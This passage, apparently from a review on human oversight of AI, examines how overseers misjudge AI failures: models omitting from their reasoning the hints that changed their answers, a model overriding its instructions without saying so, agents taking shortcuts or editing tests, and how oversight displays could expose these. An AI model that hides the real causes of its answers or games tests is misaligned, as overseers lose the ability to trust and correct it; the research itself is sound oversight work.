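Deleting the restatement makes no difference because the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem itself. Yet a reader who says the target sentence comes from the stated length of a sprint isn't obviously wrong. When two sources supply the same fact, removing either one alone has no effect, although removing both would. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a problem for any test that removes one possible cause at a time.

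In another problem, Carla has to restart a download. The target sentence is about whether she loses the progress made so far. The most popular choice was the sentence that mentions restarting the download from the beginning, which is on the same subject. The correct answer was a sentence about breaking the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote a near copy in its place, "Let me break it down step by step", and may have got to the question about lost progress a little later. The method counts this as a change because it compares only the next sentence.

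The method also can't test the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write it again if the researchers deleted it. The options therefore excluded the sentence that many readers would consider first.

The experiment shows that people can't predict what happens when a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, even when they are asked to predict exactly that and a hint gives them part of the result. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand where the content of the reasoning comes from. Overseers usually need to know what changed the final answer, which is a different question. Both models solved all of these problems correctly, and the researchers didn't measure whether they would still have done so with a sentence deleted.

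### Causes that written reasoning leaves out

Real models leave out influences on their answers, as the AI system in the hint example did. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. One of the six kinds of hint went unacknowledged almost two thirds of the time.

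The overseer in the hint example assumes that hints work only through the reasoning. If the true effect were 60 percentage points, this overseer would estimate it at about 15 points for the model with the lower rate and 49 points for the model with the higher rate.

An overseer's estimate could also depend on which text they read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. This is a loose test, since text can mention a hint without identifying it as a cause of the answer. Still, people who see only the final answer and its explanation probably see far fewer of the causes.

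These rates are hard to measure precisely. Young reports that three automatic methods classified the same cases and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some of the methods barely agreed on cases where the user had suggested an answer. The rate also depends on the type of influence. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer who saw the model acknowledge so many harmful hints might conclude that it reports everything that influences its answers.

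Models can also leave out their reason for departing from a task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classifies the reasoning of three models in such cases. GPT-4o's reasoning was typically about the document's structure and never included the fact that the model was overriding its instructions. A Claude Sonnet model more often assessed whether the request was safe, which wasn't part of its instructions. This reasoning looks responsible, and a reader who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell that anything is wrong.

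All of these models are older than today's best ones, so the exact rates may no longer apply. More importantly, the experiments measure what models write, not what people believe about it. Overseers will make the predicted error only if they also assume that the reasoning is complete. The closest evidence comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers took an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. Nobody seems to have shown people reasoning that sometimes omits a hint and asked them to estimate the hint's effect.

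Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the reasoning only has to correlate with misbehaviour, not describe everything the model computes. That correlation is enough for deciding which tasks to inspect, but not for predicting the effect of removing a hint or changing an instruction, which overseers can get wrong if their causal graph is missing an arrow.

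### Radiologists and the shared X-ray

The best evidence for a graph error among people who use AI comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

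The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

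Agarwal and colleagues considered two possible mistakes. Radiologists might give the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They might also treat the two as independent evidence, although both come largely from the same X-ray. The researchers described both mistakes with a single equation:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading)

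The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Taking logarithms lets us add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. For a radiologist who combined everything correctly, b and d would both be 1, and the evidence from the AI would include only what its prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading.

Underweighting the AI makes b smaller than d in the equation. Ignoring the overlap instead changes the evidence term, because the radiologist counts everything that someone who hadn't seen the X-ray would learn from the AI's prediction.

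To separate them, the researchers needed to know how each radiologist judged a case without the AI. In two of their three experimental designs, the same radiologist read the same case with and without the AI's predictions. In one of these, the readings were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the case. The researchers then calculated the evidence from the AI both with and without taking the radiologist's own reading into account, and checked which version better matched the radiologists' final estimates.

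The version that ignores the overlap fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 for the version that accounts for it. A third version, which also accounts for the patient's other conditions, scored 29.27. In the best-fitting version, the weight on the AI's predictions (b) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologists' own reading (d) was 0.88. Radiologists were therefore making both mistakes, ignoring the overlap and giving the AI's predictions less than a third of the weight they gave their own reading.

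Uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. This supports the conclusion, because underweighting the AI can't explain the drop in accuracy. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change improves. Someone who ignores the overlap can go too far, or even in the wrong direction.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the chance at 40%. The AI predicts 30%. That is three times the usual rate, so it would be evidence of the condition to someone who hadn't seen the X-ray. A radiologist who added all of this evidence to their own would arrive at 72%, or at 50% using the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow. If it already captures everything the X-ray can reveal, the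 radiologist should lower their estimate to 30%.

Similarly, in the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correctly combining the evidence would have lowered them.

### Which of the two mistakes is a graph error

In causal terms, the X-ray affects both readings:

radiologist's reading ← X-ray → AI's prediction

The condition affects the X-ray, and clinical history gives the radiologist some further information. A radiologist who ignores the overlap reasons as if the two readings had only the condition in common:

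radiologist's reading ← condition → AI's prediction

This is the missing shared cause from the example of the two AI reviewers with the same blind spots. Underweighting the AI is a different kind of mistake, because the radiologist's graph includes the AI's prediction but gives it too little weight.

The two mistakes partly cancel out. If the overseer in the earlier example applied the radiologists' weights to the two identical reviewers, they would be 83% sure of a fault when both reported one, instead of 94%. The true figure is 80%. Someone who checked only whether this overseer was overconfident would find little wrong. The error from leaving out a cause would still appear in particular cases, as it did when the AI was unsure.

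Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had a wrong mental model of the AI or just combined the evidence badly. The instructions stated that the AI used only the chest X-ray, and participants had to pass a comprehension test before starting. The radiologists may therefore have known about the shared cause without being able to work out how much it mattered in each case. Someone in that position might reasonably discount every AI prediction by the same amount, which would also produce a low b. If so, the missing arrow describes how radiologists calculate but not what they would say if asked.

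The AI's help also affected radiologists differently. About 48% did better with it than without it, so the average result is a poor guide to how it affects any one radiologist.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People may also expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks as a human would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their theory, a person treats the difficulty of a task for the AI as a mixture:

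perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ measures how much the person projects, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The person also thinks that a single level of ability determines how well the AI does on every task, and so takes a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and a success on a hard task as a sign of high ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 problems from international school maths tests to compare ChatGPT 3.5's results with what 911 participants predicted. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and did about equally well on those that people found easy and hard. The participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. On the easiest problems, they expected only about half as many failures as there were.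 This is one of the few measured cases of people neglecting an AI's failures.

Participants also revised their expectations of ChatGPT as the theory predicts. They raised them more after seeing it solve a problem that people found hard, and lowered them more after seeing it fail at one that people found easy.

To see whether experience would correct the mistake, Dreyfuss and Raux had people delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random human or an AI, and showed them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The success rates were:

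| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that people find hard | 23% | 66% |

Participants made a final choice about whether to give the AI each type of problem. The best policy was to give it only the hard problems. When the instructions presented the AI as a character called Morgan, 55% of participants chose the best policy and 34% gave the AI every type of problem. When the instructions presented it as a black box, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it every type.

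The mistake can persist after 60 observations, but only in a minority of people. The theory predicts that if everyone projected completely, nobody would settle on using the AI for just one type of problem, but most participants did.

The evidence they saw was also fairly weak. If a participant sent 15 of the 30 easy problems to humans and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time by chance. Participants also had little to gain from choosing well, since the best policy succeeded on 72% of problems and giving everything to the AI succeeded on 66%. Neither point explains why the human-like presentation made such a difference. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difference remained after they accounted for people's higher initial expectations of Morgan.

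The size of the improvement is less certain. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box presentation also reduced the share of people who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems more clearly for the second sample because they think many participants in the first had misjudged which problems people find hard.

A field experiment with 905 parents found the same kind of reasoning outside mathematics. The parents saw real answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would give, such as a discussion of baby food brands. The second group lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the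 first group. But the chatbot's overall accuracy was high, and a strange mistake was no more informative about that accuracy than a natural one.

### An arrow too many

In a causal graph, these participants have drawn an arrow that doesn't belong there:

difficulty for people → AI fails

Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test a causal graph, so this reading is an inference. It also doesn't fit the fixed-graph theory very well, because in that theory an extra arrow does no harm. Participants who kept relying on human difficulty must have started with a firm belief about the arrow's strength, or must not have compared the right results.

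Dreyfuss and Raux therefore use Esponda and Pouzo's framework, in which people choose, from the models they are willing to consider, the one that best fits what they observe. Their participants don't consider a model in which the AI is better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. The instructor who misjudged praise and criticism made a similar mistake.

The model in the maths experiments dates from August 2023, and newer models would do much better on school problems. People may still judge an AI by human standards, but how badly this misleads them depends on how the AI's mistakes differ from human ones. Overseers who judge it this way would check tasks that people find hard too often and tasks that people find easy too seldom, so they would tend to neglect failure mechanisms that affect the easy tasks.

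### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task.

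For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. A small language model trained on these judgments could predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and it did much better than a baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct. Wrong answers seemed to change beliefs more often than right ones.

Vafa and colleagues compared these generalisations with the actual performance of eight models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers, and varied the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored best when this penalty equalled the one for not trusting a right answer, and worst when it was so high that people should rely on a model only if they are 99% sure of it. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but people were too ready to trust them on the questions they got wrong. Llama-2 correctly answered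 a question about income and saving but then failed at basic arithmetic.

This last result is less certain than the judgments themselves. At the highest penalty, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, both on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the difference could be due to chance. The scores also rely on the trained model's predictions of what people would believe about each system, because participants had judged an unnamed language model. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

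Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people link two questions when they think the same ability is behind both, as with mathematics and physics but not mathematics and literature. This too has a natural reading as a causal graph:

success on one task ← ability → success on another

The radiologists overlooked a shared cause, whereas people who generalise too far rely on one that is weaker than they think or doesn't exist.

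People may generalise more widely when a single assistant does many jobs. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants in controlled simulations carried expectations from their most recent task into the next one, as though they had one overall picture of the AI. The researchers treat this as an error because they think people should start afresh with each task. But some carrying over is sensible if the same model does both jobs and its abilities are related, so the mistake would be to carry over too much.

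### Asking overseers for their causal model

None of these researchers asked people what they thought caused an AI system to fail and then checked which failures those people missed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although one may exist that uses different terms. The closest studies each cover part of the problem.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues measured which faults people missed and how confident they were, but not their causal beliefs. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more of the faults on some tasks than on others. They also sometimes misread the evidence from their own tests. We would expect these results whether participants lacked a good picture of what could go wrong on each task or had one but tested carelessly.

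Other researchers have tried giving people a mental model. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half first watched a video about how to use it, and the others also learned how it works. The researchers planted grammar and spelling mistakes in the assistant's suggestions to see whether people would catch them. This design can show how an explanation affects oversight, but not which causal beliefs overseers hold before anyone explains the system to them. The planted mistakes were also visible in the text, whereas the failure mechanisms that overseers neglect may leave no trace there.

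There is some evidence about what people believe. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it, and that they misunderstand what an AI product stores and reuses. Both could lead to wrong causal graphs. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers will trace a false answer to a bad source, and may not consider that the model made it up. Someone who thinks the model learns permanently from each conversation may believe in this chain:

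correction → changed model → fewer mistakes later

A model's weights don't change during a conversation. A correction affects later answers only while it remains in the model's input, or if the product saves it. An overseer who believed that corrections change the weights might correct a fault once and then stop checking for it. This is an inference, since Lin's article classifies misconceptions and doesn't test what people miss because of them.

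### Which graph errors have support

The evidence from people who use AI is uneven across the errors that causal graphs can describe:

| Error in the graph | Evidence from people using AI | Did the researchers test a graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing shared cause | Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading | No, but their statistical model matches one |
| Misplaced arrows between reasoning steps | People barely beat chance at identifying which sentence mattered | Yes, one arrow at a time |
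| Extra arrow or shared cause | People expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do | No, they tested a model of ability |
| Missing direct arrow | Models omit influences from their reasoning, but what overseers infer is unknown | No |
| Missing variable | People overlook silent faults, for reasons that are unclear | No |
| Reversed arrow | None | No |

The evidence that people miss a shared cause is the strongest, because Agarwal and colleagues compared this explanation with others by studying professionals doing their usual work. The evidence about reasoning steps is a more direct test of arrows but depends on a questionable measure of what counts as a cause. The extra arrow is well documented for older models, though the fixed-graph theory doesn't explain why it lasts.

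No study of AI users has looked for the reversed arrow, which is central to the Dieter's Dilemma and to the example of an overseer who suppresses mentions of shortcuts. No one has tested the feedback that is supposed to follow from it, in which an overseer's actions change the records they learn from. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, people's choices determined which results they saw, but not how well the AI performed.

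The missing direct arrow would be the easiest of the untested errors to study. Researchers already know how to insert hints and measure how often a model mentions them. They could show people the model's reasoning and answers and ask how often the answers would change without the hints. If people assume the reasoning is complete, they should underestimate the hints' effect, and underestimate it more when hints are common.

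## Designing displays and explanations for overseers

A designer who knows how an overseer's causal graph is likely to be wrong can change what the overseer sees to make the error easier to notice or less harmful. Theories and experiments suggest several ways to do this, though each could backfire. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people judging abstract systems, so applying it to overseers is an inference except where a study of AI users supports it.

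### Asking about actions instead of diagrams

A designer first needs to know what the overseer believes. In Ambuehl and Huang's experiment, numerical answers about interventions were a much better guide to people's choices than diagrams were.

In the hint example, the designer could ask how many of 100 questions the system would answer with B if somebody removed the hint. An overseer who thinks hints work only through the written reasoning would say about 36, but the true number is 10. The designer could then ask how much effect the hint would have if the reasoning stayed the same. This overseer's graph implies no effect, but the true effect is 60 percentage points.

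Ambuehl and colleagues describe two other studies that favour numerical questions over drawings. Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) found that people's answers came closer to the true system than their drawings did, though this result depends on very strong assumptions. Green and colleagues (2003) found something similar in social psychology. Tatlidil and colleagues suspect the questions work better because people have to consider every possible connection to answer them.

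This is a drawback for an organisation that wants to know which failure mechanisms its overseers neglect. It would do better to ask an open question first, such as "What might make this task go wrong?", and ask for numbers afterwards. The extra attention is helpful if the aim is to train overseers.

There are too many possible questions for anyone to answer them all. With n yes-or-no variables, we can ask about any one of them while each of the others is set to yes, set to no, or left alone. That makes n × 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions, or 27 for three variables and 1,458 for six. But most overseers control only a few variables, so a handful of questions about the actions they can take may be enough.

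### Showing where two accounts disagree

About three fifths of Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects consistently rejected wrong models, but they had to find the relevant charts among 18. A designer could do this part of the work by comparing two accounts of an AI system and displaying only the correlation on which they disagree. For the constructed examples used earlier, the display would look like this:

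| What the overseer believes | What this implies | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Hints work only through the written reasoning | When the reasoning mentions no hint, B is equally common with and without one | 70% with a hint, 10% without |
| Mentioning shortcuts causes them | When the reasoning mentions no shortcut, shortcuts are equally common with suppression on and off | 20% with suppression on, 0% with it off |
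| Two AI reviewers make independent mistakes | The reviewers disagree on 32% of the code | They never disagree |
| Strict tests only reduce ordinary mistakes | Without an ordinary mistake, harm is equally common under strict and lenient tests | 15% under strict tests, 7% under lenient ones |

In each row the overseer can see the conflict without calculating anything. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that people struggle to judge how closely a model fits the data, but many can tell whether the data contain the correlations that a causal story implies. The seaweed farmers' behavior gives some support from outside the laboratory, since they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a table with the right comparison.

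The display could mislead people when failures are rare. If an agent takes shortcuts on 1% of tasks, there is a 37% chance that 100 tasks with suppression on will include no shortcuts. The display would then show 0% in both groups and seem to confirm the wrong graph. The display would need to show how many tasks each figure is based on.

The designer also has to think of the right alternative, because if both accounts are wrong, an overseer who sees one fail may adopt the other.

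### Letting overseers change an input and rerun

Some accounts agree about every correlation, so no chart can separate them. Suppose that misreadings, wrong tests and wrong code tend to occur together. The agent may misread the request and therefore write both the wrong tests and the wrong code, or it may find wrong tests already in the project and misread the request because of them:

wrong tests ← misreading → wrong code

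wrong tests → misreading → wrong code

These graphs are Markov equivalent, but when the overseer corrects the tests and reruns the task, the code will improve only if the tests caused the misreading.

Coenen and colleagues (2015) asked people which of two graphs matched a three-variable system. When people could intervene freely, they chose correctly 87% of the time. In Lagnado and Sloman (2004), people who watched 50 trials of a three-variable system and then chose among five graphs did no better than chance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because guessing would be right half the time in the first task and a fifth of the time in the second. However, Ambuehl and colleagues, who describe both experiments, report that people typically learn causal structure better when they can intervene. People also do better when they know the order of events, when the system has little randomness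 and when each effect has few causes. Logs can show overseers the order of events, but an AI agent's failures may be quite random and have many causes.

A single rerun can mislead an overseer when an agent's behavior is partly random. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on 20% of its attempts at any task, whatever the overseer does. The overseer catches it taking one, tells it not to discuss shortcuts, and runs the task again. The agent will take no shortcut on 80% of these reruns, so the instruction will usually seem to have worked. Yeung and Griffiths (2015) found that people expect a main cause to produce its effect almost every time, so they may be too ready to believe this. A better tool would run the task many times with the new instruction and many times without it, and the overseer would see a rate of about 20% either way.

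Reruns can also mislead an overseer who removes only one of two sources for the same fact. The overseer will see no change and may conclude that the agent didn't use the removed source. Frechette and colleagues (2024) and Fernbach and Sloman both found that interventions can also lead people to add direct arrows that don't belong in their graph.

In the closest test with readers of AI output, Levy and colleagues' participants barely beat chance, which is discouraging. But they saw only part of the result of a single deletion that someone else had made, whereas Coenen's participants chose their own interventions.

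### Naming mechanisms that the overseer has left out

Overseers won't test a failure mechanism they have never thought of. The fault-tree experiments suggest that an incomplete list of causes makes this worse, because people attribute failures from the missing causes to the listed ones. A display should therefore name all the known failure mechanisms, even those that nobody can measure yet.

Telling overseers how an AI works may not be enough to correct their causal model of it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment ignored the overlap between the AI's predictions and their own reading, even though they had been told in the instructions what its predictions were based on.

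Adding a true cause can even make a graph worse. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a sender who can't falsify data but can choose which variables to reveal. In their example, people with an MBA earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and higher earnings. An employee knows about the correlation and considers two explanations, that the degree raises earnings or that high earners choose to take it.

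The business school then points out that job experience also affects earnings. In the data, experience is unrelated to having an MBA overall, but the two are correlated among people with similar earnings. If high earners chose to take the degree, experienced people would earn more and would therefore be more likely to have one, which they aren't. The only graph of these three variables that fits the data is

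MBA → earnings ← experience

The employee therefore concludes that the degree raises earnings. The school has persuaded them of something false by revealing only true data.

Burkovskaya and Starkov call a person naive if they accept any graph that fits the data, and sophisticated if they accept a causal claim only when every graph that fits the data supports it. The school misleads even sophisticated employees, because both kinds consider only the variables they know about. An employee who suspected a hidden common cause could explain the same data without believing that the degree has an effect.

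Something similar could happen on an oversight display. Suppose that an agent tends to write longer reasoning on hard tasks and also gets more of them wrong:

| | Share of all tasks | Reasoning is long | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Easy tasks | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The length of the agent's reasoning makes no difference to its accuracy among hard tasks or among easy ones. But over all tasks, the agent is wrong 42% of the time when its reasoning is long and 18% of the time when it is short. An overseer who doesn't know about task difficulty might mistakenly believe that the agent writes more when it is already going wrong, but this belief gives them no reason to interfere.

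Now suppose the display adds random outages of a search tool, which also cause wrong answers but don't affect the length of the reasoning. An overseer who thinks like the employee will conclude that long reasoning causes wrong answers. They may then tell the agent to write less, which won't make it more accurate and will leave them with less reasoning to read. If the display had shown difficulty first, they would have seen that length didn't affect accuracy.

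Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that this kind of deception has limits. No choice of variables can convince a sophisticated person of the exact reverse of a true causal direction. New variables also cannot refute a graph that only simplifies the truth, so an overseer whose graph is correct but crude will add the new detail and keep the rest.

False links are much easier to create than to remove, because disclosing one or two well-chosen variables can create a link, but removing it requires disclosing every common cause. If the employer tells the employee about ability but not about social skills, the degree and earnings will still be correlated among people of equal ability, and the employee will still believe that the degree raises earnings.

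The order in which the parties speak also matters. Suppose the employer speaks first and points to a scholarship lottery that affects who takes the degree but is unrelated to earnings. The employee will conclude that high earnings lead people to take the degree, which is also false. The school can't then persuade the employee by mentioning experience, because no graph of the four known variables fits the data. A regulator who began with both common causes would protect the employee against both stories.

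A designer should show shared causes, such as task difficulty, before causes that act on their own. Overseers also have reason to be careful when a developer corrects their causal model. Burkovskaya and Starkov describe "persuasion by nitpicking", in which a persuader disproves one mistaken part of a naive person's graph and offers a replacement graph that also reverses a correct belief.

These results are purely theoretical. Ambuehl and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would reverse an arrow, as the theory assumes, or look for further variables that let them keep their original belief.

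### Explaining why errors happen

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 15% of the harmless ones. Then only about 5% of the flagged actions are harmful. Someone who neglects the base rate will think the figure is far higher.

Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) found that people are less prone to this mistake in a medical problem if they learn what causes the false alarms. In the usual version, people read only that some women without breast cancer, say 15%, get a positive mammogram. In a causal version, they might read that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of these women test positive. The false alarm rate is the same, but people now know the cause. An oversight display could likewise explain that 30% of harmless actions delete temporary files and that the monitor flags half of these.

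The causal story may explain only part of the improvement. *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that separated the causal story from evidential impact, which is how strongly a piece of evidence changes a belief. The results supported a combination of the two explanations, in which how much people rely on evidential impact depends on how clear the causes are.

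Explanations of an AI system's individual decisions can lead overseers to mistake a cause of the system's prediction for a cause of the outcome it predicts. Many systems give counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would have changed if the input had been different. Suppose an AI predicts illness partly from the number of medicines a patient takes. It would predict less illness if the patient took fewer medicines, but stopping the medicines wouldn't necessarily make the patient healthier. The explanation is evidence of an arrow from medicines to the AI's prediction, but an overseer may wrongly add one from medicines to illness.

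*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 participants in total. Counterfactual explanations made people more likely to think that the features an AI used were causes in the real world. A warning that AI systems capture correlations, which aren't necessarily causal, reduced the effect.

Explanations may affect experts too. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and real-estate professionals estimating the prices of German apartments. Some participants saw an AI's predictions with an explanation of the features behind them. Bauer and colleagues conclude that such explanations can change how users understand the world. An overseer who learns about a subject partly from the AI's explanations could then find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong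 about it.

Designers can't just ask users which explanations help. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 participants, who judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. Yet they predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones.

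More recent research suggests that how a designer presents the AI itself affects how well people delegate to it. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants delegated better to an AI presented as a black box than to one presented as a human-like character, though only in one of two samples. Still, designers can easily avoid giving an AI a human name.

### Doing the arithmetic for overseers

Each failure mechanism on a display gives the overseer more to combine. Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), in *Model Uncertainty*, tested how people cope when two models might be right. Participants estimated the value of fictitious companies. One formula used the chief executive's competence and the supporting staff, the other used the number of products and the cost of research, and only one of them was correct. A signal that was right 65% of the time told participants which one it was, so the best estimate was

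0.65 × likelier formula's value + 0.35 × other formula's value

Some participants saw both values, while others had to calculate them. Among those who had to calculate, 80% of estimates relied entirely on the likelier formula, compared with 59% among those who saw the values. The main analysis covers 230 people who had solved both practice problems, so they could do the calculations. Those who had to calculate spent about 14 seconds per company on the likelier formula and 3 seconds on the other.

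In follow-up experiments, participants who had to calculate were also more confident in their estimates, even though fewer of those estimates were close to the best one. So an overseer's confidence is a poor sign that a display is working.

Suppose an agent's rate of wrong code has risen from 23% to 34%. The overseer thinks there is a 65% chance that a new version of the agent is responsible and a 35% chance that users are writing vaguer requests. If the overseer goes back to the old version, they should expect the rate to fall by 0.65 × 11, or about 7 percentage points. An overseer who considers only the more likely explanation will expect a fall of 11. A display could show the fall expected under each explanation (11 points and 0) next to the combined figure of about 7.

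This would probably help only some overseers, since most estimates ignored the less likely formula even when participants didn't have to calculate. Somebody also has to choose the probabilities, and showing a combined figure without the separate predictions would hide the disagreement that could expose a wrong account. This approach is also in tension with naming every known failure mechanism, so a designer might list them all but calculate predictions only for the few that would change what the overseer does.

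### Allowing for wrong beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose leaving the overseer's beliefs uncorrected and accounting for them later when AI systems learn from people's ratings. In an early experiment they cite, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the trainers had known about this mistaken belief, they could have counted the rating as a reward for grasping.

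Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the code works and whether the agent edited a test. Their belief model specifies how strongly each feature is really present in each piece of behaviour, and how strongly the overseer believes it is present after each observation. The overseer also places some value on each feature, which the trainers don't know. Adding up over all the features gives

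rating = sum of (believed strength × value)

true worth = sum of (actual strength × value)

The trainers use the ratings to work out the values, and the values to work out the true worth. For example, suppose that an overseer rates two pieces of work:

| | What the overseer believes | What really happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Working code, no edited test | Broken code, edited test | 10 |
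| Second task | Working code, edited test | Working code, edited test | −5 |

If the agent took the first rating at face value, it would learn that breaking the code and editing the test earns 10 points. The belief model instead implies that working code is worth 10 and, from the second rating, that an edited test is worth −15. So the first piece of work was worth −15.

Without the second rating, the trainers couldn't tell how much the overseer dislikes edited tests, because the overseer would never have knowingly rated one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains. This holds, for instance, if the overseer's beliefs vary enough across observations to span every combination of features that can occur. The method works worst when an overseer never believes that a certain failure mechanism is at work, because the trainers then can't infer from the ratings what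 the overseer thinks of it.

Trainers are also unlikely to know exactly which features an overseer has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore let trainers use a different belief model if it covers the true one, meaning it can represent every pattern of worth and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, it can replace the true one.

For example, the overseer may think only about how much of the code works, while the trainers record whether it handles refunds and whether it handles cancellations. The trainers' model covers the overseer's if the same weighted sum of the trainers' two features always equals the overseer's single feature, both for what happened and for what the overseer believes happened.

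Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to construct belief models of this kind, but they haven't tested the idea on people. Spiegler's theory might help by predicting what an overseer will believe, though this is an inference, and we would first need to know the overseer's causal graph. The method also comes too late for an overseer who has to decide now whether to stop an agent.

### Current guidance on oversight interfaces

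Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may depend on interfaces that provide metrics for the relevant risks, explanations, and information about uncertainty. They add that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. The measures above are consistent with this guidance but more specific. An interface could display a risk metric, such as how often an agent mentions shortcuts, and still mislead an overseer whose remedy changes the metric but not the risk.

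Gaube and colleagues also distinguish people who check single outputs in real time from people who look for patterns over many tasks and can have the system redesigned. A comparison such as the one between 70% and 10% in the hint example requires data from many tasks, so someone who reviews one answer at a time won't see it unless a colleague or a display shows it to them.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked potential overseers what they need. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had awarded unfairly.

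From these workshops, Faas and colleagues identified four needs: a clear role, insight into how the AI makes decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI. They combined these with a theory of satisfying work to produce 12 design considerations. Their emphasis on motivation is a useful corrective, since an overseer with 15 seconds per answer has no time for a long list of failure mechanisms or a series of reruns. The workshops explored what people want from an interface, but didn't measure whether the resulting designs help overseers catch more errors.

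Researchers have tested most of the measures only in abstract tasks:

| Measure | Best evidence that it could help | Evidence from people using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about interventions | Numerical answers predict choices, and drawings don't | None |
| Show where two accounts disagree | Three fifths of subjects consistently reject wrong models | None |
| Let overseers change an input and rerun | People who can intervene choose the right graph 87% of the time | Readers shown part of the result of a deletion barely beat chance |
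| Name omitted mechanisms | People shown an incomplete list underestimate what is missing | Radiologists told about the shared X-ray still ignored the overlap |
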